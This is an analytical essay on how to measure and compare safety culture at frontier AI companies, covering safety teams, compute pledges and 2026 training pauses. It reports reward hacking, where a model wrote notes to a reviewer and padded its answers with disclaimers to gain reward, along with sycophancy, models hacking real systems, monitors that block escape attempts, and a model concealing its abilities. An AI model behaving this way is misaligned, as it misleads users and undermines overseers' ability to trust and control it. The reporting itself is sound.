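# Measuring and Comparing Safety Culture at Frontier AI Companies

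## What safety culture is and how to judge a sign of it

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger in practice. It shows most clearly when acting safely means delaying a launch, losing a customer or having an awkward conversation with the person in charge. The idea comes from the nuclear industry. Aviation and medicine have their own versions, and researchers now apply it to frontier AI companies, meaning those that develop, or are trying to develop, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nobody can observe a culture directly, so outsiders rely on indicators, which are observable things they take as signs of it, such as a resignation, a staff survey or a published policy. Most of the difficulty in comparing companies is in judging how much those indicators reveal about the culture.

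The nine companies that come up most often are those covered by the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese, and Mistral is French. Some do little besides AI, while Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and Alibaba Cloud belong to very large groups with other businesses. Other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, matter here because they have published safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them.

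### From Chernobyl to a definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and expanded on the idea in 1988. Neither report helped much in telling a good safety culture from a bad one, as the director general conceded in the foreword to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which INSAG wrote to fill the gap.

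INSAG defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals which ensure that, as an "overriding priority", nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". It saw two components: the framework that management builds and the way staff respond to it. INSAG expected every organisation to recognise itself in this description and reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore went on to things a visitor could check, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, whether incentives depend on production alone, and how long safety systems stay out of service.

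The Chernobyl diagnosis itself has an instructive history. INSAG went back over the accident in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), after new information had come out, and moved the main weight of the explanation from the operators' actions to the reactor's design. The finding of a poor safety culture stayed. One can read that as a sign that the diagnosis was robust, or as a sign that the concept is loose enough to fit any accident. The second reading has some support. Cooper (2016), in *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct*, reviewed thirty years of writing on the subject and found so many definitions in circulation that they confused both academics and industry. (Cooper is also the author of one of the three influential models that the review compares.)

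INSAG's wording is also less useful for comparing companies because, read strictly, it implies that an organisation that gives safety too little priority has no safety culture at all. Under the plainer definition, in terms of shared assumptions and habits, every organisation has a safety culture, whether weak or strong.

### Artefacts, stated values and assumptions

Much of this work draws on organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's model of culture. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), Schein sorts what one can learn about a group into three levels by how visible it is.

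Artefacts are whatever a newcomer can see and hear: buildings, organisation charts, rituals, published lists of values, and behaviour. Espoused values, the next level down, are what members say they ought to do. Underlying assumptions are the deepest level, and members take them so much for granted that they find any other way of acting inconceivable. Assumptions grow out of success, as when a manager's proposal keeps working until members forget that it was only a proposal.

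A company can gradually get used to danger. For example, it might shorten its testing to meet a date, see nothing bad happen, and do the same again. After several rounds, the short test becomes standard, and the person who asks for a longer one seems odd. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from older disasters, describes the space shuttle Challenger case in similar terms. A few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but the organisations around them had got used to treating degraded conditions as normal.

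On Schein's levels, a safety framework is an artefact as a document, and its promises are espoused values. A chief executive's speech about caution is also a statement of espoused values. Schein warns that some such values match the assumptions people act on, while others are ideology, rationalisation or hope, and we cannot tell which from the speech alone. A launch decision is an artefact, because Schein counts observed behaviour as one. Artefacts are easy to see but hard to interpret, so the decision alone does not reveal the assumptions behind it. A company may ship a model because its tests were reassuring, because its managers did not care about the tests, or because a rival was about to ship. It may hold a model back out of caution or because it lacks computing power.

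Kroll and colleagues report that Meta's then chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News", and they interpret the name as conveying a culture in which problems came second to growth. They may be right, but the name could also have been a joke about the meetings held there. Schein cautions that observers who interpret an artefact on its own tend to project their own feelings onto it.

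A launch decision is informative when it conflicts with what the company has said. Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advises investigators to look for conflicts between overt behaviour and espoused values, then find out what drives the behaviour. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report one such conflict in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of twelve companies' frameworks. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the document that describes a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. This mismatch alone does not identify the underlying assumption. Managers may have thought of the card as paperwork, or a stretched team may have run out of time, and these would indicate different cultures. Stelling and colleagues also note that a company may do more about risk internally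 than it discloses. They write that outsiders cannot distinguish the two kinds of mismatch without independent audits.

### Culture and climate

Safety climate is what staff say, at one moment, about how much their organisation values safety. It is the part of safety culture that questionnaires can measure. Mearns and Flin (1999), in *Assessing the state of organizational safety*, reviewed the literature and argued that culture and climate are related but distinct, though people often use the words interchangeably. They argued that "climate" is the better word for employees' perceptions, attitudes and beliefs about risk. Griffin and Curcuruto, in a later review, describe climate as shared perceptions and study it in teams as well as in whole organisations and industries. A single AI company can therefore have several climates, and its safety researchers may answer quite differently from its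 product engineers.

Schein treats climate as another artefact, produced by the assumptions but distinct from them. The distinction matters because climate can shift within weeks, after a dismissal or a well-judged speech, while assumptions are very hard to change. Questionnaires are also worst at revealing the assumptions that staff hold most strongly. If everybody at a company takes it for granted that two weeks of testing is plenty, they will sincerely report that their employer takes safety seriously.

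### The European Union's "healthy risk culture"

European regulators included a description of good safety culture in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can use to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the introduction in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission says the chapter on safety and security concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

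Under Measure 8.3 of that chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". They also promise to see that the people responsible for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. Seven examples of indicators follow:

- Leaders set the tone from the top, for instance by explaining the company's framework to staff.
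- Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and can challenge them.
- People who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on the reports.
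- The company informs workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. Retaliation here includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace.

This list is sensible but less demanding than it looks. "Reasoned and balanced" is a weaker standard than INSAG's "overriding priority", since a company might meet it by carefully weighing a danger against the disadvantage of falling behind its rivals, yet still not give safety overriding priority. The legal wording is also imprecise. Measure 8.1, on who holds responsibility for risk, lists arrangements and includes a presumption that a company which adopts all of them has fulfilled its duty. Measure 8.3 gives only examples,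 joined by "and/or", and doesn't specify a required survey score or how many reports would count as active use.

Outsiders also can't see most of the seven. Anyone can check whether a whistleblower policy is on a company's website, but retaliation usually becomes known only if the person who suffered it speaks up. Judging the rest requires access to staff and records, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading companies, assigns this to auditors. It borrows from safety engineering a scale of cultures that runs from "pathological", marked by blame and denial, up to "generative". Auditors would check that policies exist and also judge whether a company looks for hidden faults before they cause incidents.

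### Four tests for an indicator

The first test of an indicator is validity, meaning whether it tracks safety culture or something else, such as company size or press attention. The amount of safety material a company publishes is a doubtful indicator. SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, based its 2024 ratings on every public document it could find. For their 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI looked only at companies' frameworks, partly because companies differ so much in how much they publish that counting everything could favour the larger ones. This made the comparison fairer but also narrower, because framework scores measure only what companies have promised.

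An indicator is reliable if different people, or the same people on another day, get the same reading from it. Stelling and colleagues had two researchers do the first scoring and two more review all of it, using a checklist for each of 65 criteria. They still say that reasonable evaluators might disagree, because the line between "partially addressed" (worth 25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not sharp. Their study gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, the website AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. As Stelling and colleagues argue, most of this difference probably comes from measuring different things, so it bears more on validity than on reliability.

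A company can fake the signs of a safety culture. Kroll and colleagues describe "symbolic compliance", in which firms take on the appearance of safety without changing their core practices. Documentation makes this easy, and a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. Appointing an official critic can also be symbolic: Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was not authentic or colleagues saw it as a procedural exercise. They would look for whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that nobody has to reargue the point each time. As a rule, signs that cost a company little deserve little weight, so holding back a finished product for three months is stronger evidence than publishing a page of principles.

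The last test is whether we know if an increase in the sign is good or bad. INSAG wanted staff to report their own errors, and it warned managers not to punish people in ways that encourage concealment. It praised plants where staff reported even errors with no apparent consequences. By that standard, a rise in reports is good. Yet INSAG also listed the number and severity of significant events among its plant safety indicators, where a rise is bad. An AI company that discloses twenty incidents may be more dangerous than one that discloses none, or it may just be more honest. Resignations are ambiguous in the same way.

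### How far one sign should move an opinion

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the culture is weak divided by its probability if the culture is strong. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

Take an invented example. Suppose that in any given year the probability of at least one public resignation over safety is 0.6 at a company with a weak culture and 0.3 at a company with a strong one. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Somebody who began undecided, at 50% for each, should now think:

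P(weak, given a resignation) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 67%

That is a noticeable shift but far from proof, and it depends on the 0.3 assumed for the strong company. Companies that care about safety may hire more people who worry about it, and those people are more willing to resign in public. If that raises the strong company's figure to 0.6 also, the ratio is 1 and the resignation isn't evidence either way, however dramatic the letter. If it raises the figure to 0.8, the resignation is weak evidence of a strong culture.

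The same sum works for years in which nothing happens. All the numbers in this table are invented, and each row starts from 50%.

| Observation | Probability if weak | Probability if strong | Ratio | Belief that the culture is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public resignation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% |
| A public resignation, where strong cultures hire more worried people | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 50% |
| A year without one | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 36% |
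| A year without one, at a company whose departures hardly ever become public | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% |

The bottom row is why a lack of public evidence should count neither for nor against a company. A lack of reported problems is reassuring only if problems would have become public. If journalists seldom cover a company, or its former staff have signed agreements not to criticise it, we would expect a year without reported problems from either kind of culture.

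A second resignation would double the odds again, raising the probability to 80%, but only if it were independent of the first. If two colleagues leave over the same quarrel, their resignations are closer to one observation than to two. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, so the ratio is useful mainly as a reminder to anyone citing a sign of bad culture to ask how often a good culture would have produced it.

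### Why AI companies are harder to compare than reactors or airlines

Operators of nuclear plants count unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses and safety events, and INSAG held that in the long run a plant's safety performance reflects its culture. A judgement about a plant's culture can therefore eventually be checked against its safety record. Frontier AI has no comparable public data. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and they doubt that AI developers can safely do the same. Some of the possible harms are irreversible, capabilities can improve faster than safeguards, and a model might hide its abilities from testers.

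Records of incidents may improve. Signatories of the EU Code must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within fifteen if it has seriously harmed someone's health. The Code also requires them to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but this requirement does not mention incident reports. The AI Office could therefore have comparable figures well before anyone else does.

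Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, think people make too much of AI's novelty. Their best evidence is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its practitioners get management to agree in advance how much failure is tolerable, and when a service exceeds that "error budget", new launches wait. Leaders can override the rule, but the discipline deliberately makes this hard. This is a persuasive precedent for habits, and it comes from the same industry. It helps less with measurement, because outages are frequent and easy to count, and they cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a firm's own interests, the pressure has to come from outside.

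The companies also disagree about what the danger is. INSAG could speak of the attention that an issue's significance warrants because nobody who runs a reactor disputes that a release of radiation is significant. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leadership consistently downplays frontier risk, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause, all on condition that rivals stop too. The Canadian developer Cohere leaves self-replicating AI out of its framework because it considers the studies behind the worry methodologically immature. Scholars disagree too, and Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from hypothetical future systems. A company that sincerely doubts a hazard and spends nothing on it does not believe it is neglecting safety. Whether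 its decision reflects a weak culture or a sound forecast depends on who turns out to be right. A partial remedy is to judge each company first on the hazards it acknowledges, though this favors companies that acknowledge few.

Company size distorts nearly every other sign of safety culture. The EU Code allows for size by letting small and medium-sized companies give oversight of risk to one board member, where a large company needs a committee or an independent body. Raw counts are not adjusted for size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every safety researcher has a 1% chance of resigning in public in a given year. A company with ten safety researchers will see at least one such resignation in about 10% of years, and a company with a hundred will see one in about 63%, even if their cultures are the same. A fair comparison therefore needs a rate per person, which requires knowing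 how many people work on safety at each company.

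## The authority and resources of safety teams

A safety team at an AI company tests models for dangerous abilities, studies why they misbehave and builds safeguards. Its ability to act on a danger depends on whether it has a formal right to stop a launch or a training run, whether the company uses that right, how much staff, computing power and money the team has, and where it sits in the hierarchy. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A team with a veto may lack the computing power for the tests that would justify using it. If the chief executive listens to the team, it may get the decision it wants even without a veto.

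Companies describe many of the formal rights in their safety frameworks, so outsiders can look them up. Outsiders learn that a company has used one of these rights only if the company announces it or somebody leaks it. Companies mostly keep safety teams' resources secret.

### Who can stop a model, and who can overrule them

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group can recommend approving a launch, running more tests, or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could also delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.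 A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it.

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the advisory group. The leaders who can reject the group's advice are also responsible for launch dates and revenue. But someone has to be responsible for the company as a whole, and executives who could not overrule the group could still choose its members. The error budgets used in site reliability engineering suggest a compromise in which leaders can override a rule, but only with difficulty. The most useful evidence would be how often leadership has rejected the group's advice, which a policy document cannot show.

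OpenAI has a separate rule for stopping work already in progress. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This leaves the decision with people, some of whom may want the run to finish, although a press report, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), described the pause as automatic. Anthropic's equivalent is closer to automatic. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), software monitors models during certain tests, blocks an apparent attempt to escape before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a human.

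For larger decisions, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, this officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in 2024. As a cofounder he is hard to ignore, but he also helps lead the research that the officer is supposed to check. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's directors but cannot veto a launch. It exerts influence through the board, which can replace a chief executive but would be slow to stop a training run.

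The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lists three review councils, joined by "and/or", that might approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. The Future of Life Institute says it remains unclear which body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executives, and recommends appointing an executive risk officer.

Meta's 2025 framework commits the company to stop developing a model if it cannot reduce the model's critical risks, and leaves that judgement to senior decision-makers. Since mid-2025, Meta's most ambitious AI work has been in Meta Superintelligence Labs, under its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. The framework does not name a safety officer who must approve a release, so we can't say how many steps a tester's concern must go through to reach the person who decides.

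The Future of Life Institute reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, which asked about safety teams, so the first finding may reflect the missing response as much as the lack of a team. The second is more informative because it concerns the company's own published rules. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no framework, so there are no formal halting rights to compare. Alibaba Cloud does divide safety work between a team for its Qwen models and the wider group's security team.

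Having the right to stop is also different from promising to use it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By the end of August, Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training without waiting for others to do the same. Anyone judging these two companies by their written pledges would have underestimated their readiness to pause that summer.

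### The 20% pledge

The best-documented test of resources began in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. (Compute means computing power, chiefly time on specialised chips.)

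Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Leike complained, among other things, that the team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research to help meet its safety goals. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its compute had never come close to 20% and that leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

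That summer, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told US senators who had asked about the pledge that the 20% had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team. The original wording gives this some support. The announcement promised the compute for solving superintelligence alignment, called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet", and said other teams would contribute. But safety work across the company is a much broader category than superintelligence alignment, and could include filtering abusive content or testing products about to be released. On Kwon's reading, OpenAI could keep its promise even if the new team got too little compute.

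The denominator is just as slippery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge is then worth 20 units, or 5 a year. Suppose also that the company uses 25 units in the first year and triples its use every year, buying more as it goes:

| Year | Compute the company uses | Compute under the pledge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
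| 2 | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 225 | 5 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 675 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

OpenAI would have met the literal terms of its commitment while spending 2% of its compute on the problem, though most people who heard "20%" surely expected more.

The episode is good evidence that the Superalignment team got much less than its members understood OpenAI to have promised. Several people with direct knowledge agreed on this, and the company disputed the scope of the pledge without showing what the team had received. The episode is weaker evidence about OpenAI's total spending on safety, which those people may not have known. It provides little evidence about how OpenAI compares with its rivals, since a company that made no such pledge could give its safety team equally little without breaking a promise.

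### Dissolved and relocated teams

OpenAI has since closed other groups. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. In February 2026 it dissolved the Mission Alignment team, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. OpenAI described that change as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company, and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist.

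By OpenAI's account, its Mission Alignment team of six or seven people helped staff and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI. Unlike Superalignment, it did not research how to control models, so counting its end as the loss of a second alignment team would overstate what OpenAI gave up. But a company that cuts back on explaining its purpose to its own staff may be changing in ways that matter for culture.

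Outsiders can't establish what happened to a third team, OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation, if the company moved staff but kept the team's name and function. Seven months earlier, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy behind its framework. The advertisement could mean that OpenAI was investing in safety or that an important post had been vacant.

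Meta made a similar change to OpenAI's in November 2023, when it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to teams building generative AI products. It said the move would help its safety work reach more of the company. That argument has some force, because safety researchers who sit with product engineers learn about problems sooner and can fix them while the model is still being developed. But they then depend on a product manager for their bonuses and promotions, the kind of incentive the EU Code warns about. To assess such a move, an outsider would need to know who approves the researchers' work and who sets their pay, and announcements of reorganisations seldom include either.

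Reporting lines are similarly ambiguous. According to The Information, as relayed by Intelligibberish, OpenAI's safety staff now report to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, while security reports to the company's president, Greg Brockman. Intelligibberish treats this as a demotion, partly because a "CRO" traditionally manages downside exposure, but it seems to confuse a chief research officer with a chief risk officer. A better reason for concern is that Chen also runs the research that safety staff may need to interrupt. But a research chief can order a training run stopped, while a separate safety department would first have to persuade someone who can.

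Using safety team dissolutions as an indicator also introduces a selection effect. A company can attract headlines by closing a safety team only if it first created, named and publicized one, as OpenAI did several times. A developer that never had such a team has no dissolutions, so it scores perfectly on this indicator.

### Counting people and computing power

Published counts of safety staff are scarce and rarely comparable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most work that people can) and that about 16 were left. This was an insider's estimate for a narrow group, and many other people at OpenAI worked on abuse, security and product testing. The same month, Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team said it had grown by 39% in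 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, but these percentages don't give the team's size. The known figure for Anthropic covers the whole company, which has more than 5,000 employees according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

Even if all the companies published a number, it would depend heavily on what they called safety. The rows below describe an invented company with 1,000 employees, whose jobs are the same in every row.

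| What the company counts as safety work | Staff counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling advanced models, and tests for catastrophic abilities | 30 | 3% |
| The above, plus staff who deal with abuse and harmful content | 80 | 8% |
| The above, plus security and privacy | 150 | 15% |
| The above, plus engineers who make the product more accurate and reliable | 270 | 27% |

A company that wants to look safe can publish the bottom row, and a critic can publish the top one, without either of them lying. There is a case for the wider definitions, since thieves who steal a dangerous model can misuse it however well its makers tested it. To compare two companies, we would need the same row for both.

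Anthropic's changes in the spring of 2026 show how much the definition of "safety staff" can affect a company's reported numbers. By its own account, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features in the meantime. Researchers also rotated out of model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. The 150 engineers were about 3% of the roughly 5,000 staff Anthropic had by November. Anthropic labelled their new work fairly. Had it called them all "safety staff", the safety share of its workforce would have risen by about three percentage points and fallen again a few months later, without necessarily adding anyone to study whether its models are dangerous.

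OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much inference compute (compute for running a model rather than training it) as the activities it monitors. This does not fulfil the company's 2023 pledge, which was for a share of all the compute it had secured, to be used for research on a future problem. The monitoring figure is an overhead on certain activities. If those activities made up a tenth of OpenAI's total compute, monitoring would take 2% of the total. It is still a continuing use of compute, and OpenAI states what the percentage is a share of, which most companies don't do.

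Research papers are easier to count, because companies publish them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identified 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. It included only work on large-scale accidents and misuse, so research on bias, for example, did not qualify. Counting papers favours companies that publish freely and gives a short note the same weight as a two-year project. It can also overlook a safety team that spends its time stopping bad launches, since such a team may publish nothing.

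### Launches and training runs that safety concerns held up

Decisions about particular models give a different kind of evidence. Disputes that safety staff lost would be the most useful, but outsiders hear of very few. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers said that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in trials liked it. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing it within days. The testers' concerns are known only because OpenAI disclosed them in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where it said the launch was the wrong call and promised to let such concerns block future releases.

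A few months later, Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, about a week before its planned release. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI pulls brakes on open weight AI model* reports that this was the second postponement and that Altman wanted time for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model that August. Caution is especially valuable with open weights because a developer cannot recall them once they are released.

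By 2026, the interruptions also affected training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and padding its answers with disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier version and changed the tasks that had taught it these habits. In April, it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month, after problems began appearing faster than people could fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty.

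Anthropic also acknowledges a failure in the same system. The automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, and the company had the authority to stop those tasks. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

In April Anthropic restricted the finished Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, in some cases for under $50 a run. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. The April restriction counts as evidence about Anthropic's culture because the company chose it. A list of "models held back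 for safety" that also included the June suspension would treat compliance with a government order as the company's own caution.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused staff access, used what it learned to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

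Both companies interrupted training that summer after their models broke into real systems. OpenAI's models had breached the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking ability, and it kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and described the safeguards for release.

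On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) relayed Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which it tests models. The pause had lasted "several weeks" and followed incidents disclosed on 30 July and 4 August, so it was very probably under way when Anthropic said its guardrails made one like OpenAI's unnecessary. Perhaps the company distinguished between stopping some training environments and stopping whole runs. Between 18 and 31 August, an outsider comparing the two companies would have wrongly concluded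 that only OpenAI had paused training.

Comparing the number of weeks would also be misleading, because OpenAI's two weeks covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, while Anthropic's several weeks covered only the higher-risk environments for its unreleased models. The announcements do not show which company gave up more.

In the last case, no incident prompted the delay. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the aim was to improve security and alignment, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a race where American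 companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The article also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. By a crude calculation, a company that works at double speed for 46 weeks and stops for six still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as in the previous year.

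### Costly decisions and commercial motives

These decisions should count for more than an organisation chart, since signs that a company can easily produce deserve little weight. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gives no figure. The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. In mid-August 2026, the press was reporting that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team while OpenAI was announcing the largest interruption of training it had disclosed. The reported reorganisation alone would have suggested less caution than the company showed.

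Critics reply that a pause can also be good business. Nolan points out that when both companies paused in August, they were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars, and that they seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Restricting a model can also advertise its power. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous in February 2019 and then released it in stages over the year. Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, later a cofounder of Anthropic, made the public case for holding it back.

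*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers and press attention, which pushes rivals to copy them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. These claims are compatible, but the more a practice benefits a company commercially, the less we learn about the company's culture when it adopts that practice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement. Many things affect a single day's price, so the rise shows only that investors did not visibly punish the delay, not that the delay was profitable.

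Likelihood ratios help to compare the cases, again with invented numbers. After a public hacking scandal, a company with a strong culture might pause training with probability 0.8, and one with a weak culture with probability 0.6, because regulators, customers and journalists are watching. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, which lowers the belief that the culture is weak from 50% to about 43%. A six-week delay that nobody asked for is rarer. If its probability is 0.05 for a weak culture and 0.2 for a strong one, the ratio is 0.25 and the same belief falls from 50% to 20%. But if an upcoming share sale or a nervous public makes such announcements attractive to every company, and the probability for a weak culture rises to 0.15, the ratio returns to 0.75. The November delay is therefore potentially the strongest evidence of these cases, but also the most sensitive to assumptions about motives.

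The delay also has to be real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that faking such a public pause would be egregious and that somebody inside would expose it. A third pointed to other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from improving capabilities to safety. These replies are sensible, but none of them is a measurement. Checking would require the training schedule from before the decision and a record of how the chips were used afterwards. After the August pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the standards group Guidelight AI Standards, similarly told Nolan that the field needs "predictable,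 verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. This mixed verdict fits these cases better than either the company's account or its critics'.

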